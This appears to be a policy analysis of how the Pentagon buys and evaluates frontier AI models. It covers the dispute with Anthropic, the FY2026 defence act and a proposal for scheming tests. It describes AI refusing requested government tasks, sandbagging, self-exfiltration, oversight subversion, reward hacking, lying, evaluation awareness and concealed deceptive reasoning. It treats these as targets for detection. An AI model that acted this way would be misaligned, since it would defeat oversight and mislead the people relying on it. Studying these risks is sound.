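In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype AI systems, including some for warfighting. These were "other transaction" agreements, whose terms the two sides can negotiate almost from scratch (Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*). The companies were to adapt their models to classified work, partly by fine-tuning them on the Pentagon's data. The negotiations were a good opportunity to ask for the missing measurement of how such training affects misalignment.

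The fullest public account of the department's checks comes from a lawsuit over Anthropic's model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude gained the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified work. Like the accreditation of trusted chip suppliers, these checks concerned the company and its computer security and could reveal little about what a model had learned.

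The department and outside cloud providers also test each new Claude model before it goes into service. They check its security, give it prompts that mimic real tasks, and compare its responses with a baseline and with people's responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so the results are more credible than a supplier's own. The tests should reveal a supply planner that wastes fuel or invents a depot, but they would expose the planner's hidden goal only if the prompts included passwords and a chance to store them. The court describes no such tests, although the department may run some it has not disclosed.

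Once in service, a Claude model stays the same until a new model replaces it, so retraining cannot make its test results out of date. The range of actions open to it can still grow if the department gives it new tools or wider access. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, so the company that has studied Claude's misbehaviour most closely cannot monitor the model in use. The department can, but it has been losing people who could do so independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office.

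### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In January 2026 Hegseth declared in an AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Ranking the risks this way can be reasonable. In the earlier example, a search for a hidden goal was worth $20 million to the force and cost $10 million. If the search also delayed a useful model, and that cost the force more than another $10 million, the force would do better without the search. But officials need some estimate of the risk from misalignment to make that comparison, and the strategy gives them little help. CNAS points out that the strategy never defines "alignment". An official who relied instead on the department's lexicon, which defines the word by behaviours and outputs, could sincerely conclude that a model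 with a hidden goal posed no alignment risk.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The department and Anthropic fought publicly over the "any lawful use" clause. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide service that gives staff access to commercial models. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

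Anthropic defended its proposed limits partly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and said dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

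Hegseth's main objection was that no supplier should hold a veto over the department. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that Anthropic then worked with the government to fix. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

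On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The two sides kept talking, and on 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

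The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism, and that Anthropic could not access a model once it was in service. By then the government had backed away from its allegation that Anthropic could do so, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

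On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested, and that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed in an operation.

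The September ruling left the exclusion under the 2018 law in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

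### Chosen values and accidental goals

The dispute gives the incentive argument some support. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", yet the department gave it up because of doubts about what it would do. The district court thought the real motive was anger at Anthropic's public criticism, and if so, the episode is weaker evidence about reliability. Judges and officials were also discussing something close to alignment. The D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution meant to give it values and a character as well as rules.

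But Anthropic had chosen and published these values. When they conflict with a user's wishes, Claude usually refuses. A refusal lowers the model's score on the task, so ordinary tests can detect it, and wanting equipment that works is reason enough for a buyer to object. A planner that quietly stores passwords does not refuse tasks, so its score would not drop in this way.

The law also focused on the supplier. The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage" a system or otherwise manipulate it, and the older statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". A goal that arose by accident in training involves no saboteur or adversary, so an official who discovered one might struggle to exclude the model under either definition, although the department could still decline to buy it.

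Michael's worry about a black box with hidden biases was reasonable, and it comes closest to latent misalignment. But it applies to every supplier's models, as the government's concession implies. A buyer who took it seriously would examine all of them, because replacing Claude with a rival model still leaves the buyer with a black box. The district court also noted that the government's record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases. Experiments such as *Sleeper Agents* offer an explanation that could have strengthened the government's case, but the officials who compiled the record apparently did not use it.

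A defender of the department could answer that values a developer chose deliberately can also stay hidden until conditions change. Pistillo and Stix observe that a model may follow its developer's principles and still conflict with the goals of the agency using it. Suppose a developer trains a model to protect privacy, and the model helps with thousands of routine intelligence reports. It might then withhold part of an answer during an unusual mission without saying so. Testers would have to stage unusual missions to find this conflict. If the department responds to the dispute by running such trials on all its models, it could also find some accidental goals. The new contract clause will not expose or remove such goals by itself, because permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not change what the model learned.

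The claim that the technology was too unreliable for autonomous killing also came from the seller rather than the military buyer. This is weaker evidence against the incentive argument than it seems, because the department was asking for the right to decide, and a weapon that used Claude to select targets would normally still need senior review under Directive 3000.09. Officials may have agreed with Amodei about the technology and disagreed about who should make the judgement.

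### What Congress has asked for

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 is the nearest thing to a legal duty to assess these models. It requires the Pentagon to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses, and guidelines for evaluating those it might buy. Basumallik and colleagues list what the framework must cover, including performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. None of these items explicitly mentions alignment, though the documentation could still help anyone looking for coincidences in a model's training data.

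Congress set no performance thresholds, so the team will decide how demanding the framework is. The team must finish it by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A supplier that releases three models a year would replace its model about six times between the act's passage and the 2028 deadline.

The duty to assess covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes those used only for research or testing. It would therefore cover a chatbot that helps thousands of clerks write emails but not an agent that 40 specialists use to break into enemy networks, although the agent has far more opportunity to do harm. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. The act does not make clear whether the framework would still apply to such systems.

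Section 1535 requires the department to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI, including systems that approach general human ability. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. The committee must propose a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. That mandate is broad enough to include latent misalignment, and a policy from officials this senior could make programme offices act as though they bore the whole loss from a hidden goal. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the department had set up the committee by the April deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and made suggestions that focused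 on competition with China.

According to CNAS, Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to establish standards and infrastructure for testing models before they acquire them, including commercial models for classified networks. Testing before acquisition is the best timing of the three, since a buyer has the most influence over a supplier before paying.

In the same act, Congress wrote much more precisely about threats from enemies. Section 1513 calls for an AI security framework that must address insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. It requires the department to weigh reducing security risks against slowing AI down. Officials must consider deliberately corrupted training data under this section, but not training data that accidentally lacks friendly radars.

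President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, requires steerable AI. It also gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until about 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether this review would be coordinated with the section 1533 guidelines, which are due much later. If it is not, the Pentagon could have a process for buying models quickly well before it decides how to assess them.

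The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June as S.4656, would go further than current law. It defines a set of incidents involving AI suppliers and their models, including a model's attempt to copy its own parameters without permission and "materially concerning model behavior" that the supplier had not already disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. These count as incidents even if no enemy is involved. Under such a definition, a supplier that caught its model deceiving people in a laboratory test would have something to report before the model misled a soldier.

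The bill would also require a senior official to approve high-consequence uses of AI before deployment. These include software that recommends targets and AI that supports cyber operations outside the department's networks. Directive 3000.09 does not always require senior review of either. The official would have to ensure that the department had documented the system's known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. A good list of assumptions might include "only enemy radars transmit during training", which would prompt someone to test it. But the required testing covers "expected operational conditions", including enemy interference where feasible, so a programme could still pass without testing conditions that nobody expected.

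The Senate referred Gillibrand's bill to the Armed Services Committee when she introduced it. The House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and on using AI agents quickly and at scale. These two kinds of provisions could work together if reports from the first few hundred users slowed deployment to the next few thousand. If deployment moves faster than reporting, the same fault could be in every headquarters before anyone has read the first report.

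### Adding scheming tests to the usual stages

In October 2025, Apollo Research published the most detailed proposal for testing frontier models' goals, written by Pistillo and Stix. They accept that no known test can guarantee a model will behave as intended, and suggest something more like a background check, in which testers look for evidence against the model. They base this on the Pentagon's own guidance, which says a reliable system should "dependably not do undesirable things", so the department could adopt their tests without adopting a new principle.

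They list eight behaviours that testers should try to provoke. The examples here apply them to the supply planner:

| Behaviour | What the planner might do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Switch off the log of its actions |
| Self-exfiltration | Try to copy its own parameters to another server |
| Sandbagging | Answer wrongly on purpose to hide its skill at hacking |
| Sabotage | Send fuel to the wrong depot to undermine an operation |
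| Covert whistleblowing | Email supply records to a journalist without telling its user |
| Reward hacking | Mark late deliveries as complete to raise its score |
| Covert privilege escalation | Use a stored password to open a restricted system |
| Intentional lying | Report that it checked a route when it did not |

Most of these would not change the quality of the planner's plans, so the present tests with realistic prompts could miss them. They are also general enough that testers can look for them without guessing the model's goal. For example, a planner whose goal is network access and one whose goal is a high score might both switch off the log.

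Testers would first run these trials during developmental testing, in a controlled environment, and then repeat them in operational testing under realistic conditions. Operational testing would start with unclassified information and little access, and the stakes would rise in steps. The planner might begin by reading old supply records, then place orders in an exercise, and only later connect to a live network. If the planner tried to save a password at any step, it would return to developmental testing. This staged approach suits a changing opportunity set well, because each step adds only a few new options and limits the damage if the model misuses them. Some risk would remain, because some options will exist only in the final step. Pistillo and Stix also recommend testing whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model that the other tests had missed.

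Before testing began, the department would write down the results it expected, because an office under pressure can find reasons to excuse a bad result afterwards. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a summary of the proposal, suggests that agencies could act without waiting for new rules by writing acceptable failure rates into their prototype agreements. A supplier would then win the larger production contract only if its model met those rates. In the earlier model of incentives, the office that paid to search for a hidden goal bore only a small share of the loss that goal could cause. A contract of this kind shifts part of that loss to the supplier, which has the best access to the model and would have a lot of money at stake.

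CNAS's March 2026 paper focuses on what the government would need to run such tests well. It recommends hiring people who understand alignment research, and giving experts at AI companies security clearances in advance so that agencies can call on them in a crisis. It also recommends that agencies use their purchases to support independent evaluators, because different evaluators find different problems in the same model. It proposes test environments that closely imitate military networks, similar to the ranges the military uses to practise cyber operations. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a task force on isolated "sandbox" environments for AI, though with as much emphasis on training staff as on testing models. A sandbox with dummy passwords would be a cheap way to start testing the planner.

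CNAS also makes a recommendation about training records. Developers can use cryptography to make claims about their training data that outsiders can check without seeing all of it. The maker of the radar-hunting drone could in principle prove how many of its exercises included a friendly transmitter while keeping the recordings secret. If the number were zero, a buyer would learn more from that than from the 300 clean trials. CNAS cautions that checking broader properties of the data this way, while protecting a company's trade secrets, is still a difficult research problem.

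### How the tests could mislead a buyer

Evaluation awareness could make a failure rate in a contract almost meaningless. Suppose a model lies to its users in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never lies in those. Testers will measure a rate of

2% × 20% = 0.4%.

If the contract allows the model to lie 0.5% of the time, the model passes even though it lies 2% of the time. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because it only measures the wrong rate more precisely.

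Looking inside the model may help testers detect misbehavior. CNAS reports that when Anthropic suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more. A military tester would need access to the model's parameters to try this, and a supplier may be reluctant to give it. In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators now need this access because evaluation awareness can undermine their results. A buyer negotiating a new contract is in a good position to ask for it.

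Penalties can also encourage suppliers to train models to conceal misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive someone. Suppose two suppliers offer planners that store passwords equally often. The first planner mentions this in its written reasoning, but the second has been trained not to. If the department rejects models whose reasoning looks bad, it will buy the second planner and lose its best means of catching the behaviour. CNAS warns that purchasing rules could push developers towards this kind of training. A better contract would forbid suppliers from penalising a model's written reasoning during training, and would base the department's assessment on the planner's actions. The Gillibrand bill slightly reduces the incentive to conceal, because its definition of an incident exempts behaviour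 that the supplier has already disclosed.

The same pressure applies to the eight scheming tests. A supplier with a production contract at stake will train its model on anything that resembles them. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, safety training fixed behaviour only in situations that resembled the training. The department could keep its own scenarios secret and change them for each model, as it already does with some test data. Suppliers would then know what kinds of behaviour the department was testing for, but not the specific scenarios.

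Military work makes some of the behaviours harder to score. CNAS notes that national security agencies need models that can withhold information from people without clearance and help deceive an enemy. A planner that sends a false convoy schedule over a channel the enemy is known to monitor may be following orders. Testers would have to record who authorised each deception and check that the planner never deceived its own commanders, which is more work than counting lies. Training a model to be good at authorised deception could also conceivably make unauthorised deception more likely.

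Cost is a weaker objection to testing language models than to testing weapons, because testers do not destroy anything and can run thousands of trials on rented computers. If a full set of tests cost $2 million per model and a supplier released three models a year, testing them all for two years would cost $12 million, or 6% of the ceiling on Anthropic's agreement. Finding skilled staff may be harder than finding the money.

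Secrecy is a more awkward problem because the most useful trials would imitate classified missions. Many of the researchers who know how models scheme could not see these trials, and the supplier might never learn why its model had failed. If the department published its results, both suppliers and enemies could exploit them. Section 1533 partly addresses this by requiring briefings to Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, but members will hear about progress on the framework sooner than about any particular model.

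The January strategy gives the most weight to the objection that testing causes delay. How much a delay matters depends on how long the tests take and what alternatives to the model are available. If the department replaces a model every year, two weeks of testing would take up about 4% of its service life. Under Pistillo and Stix's plan, staff could use the model for unclassified work during much of that time and would wait only for the access that makes a hidden goal dangerous.
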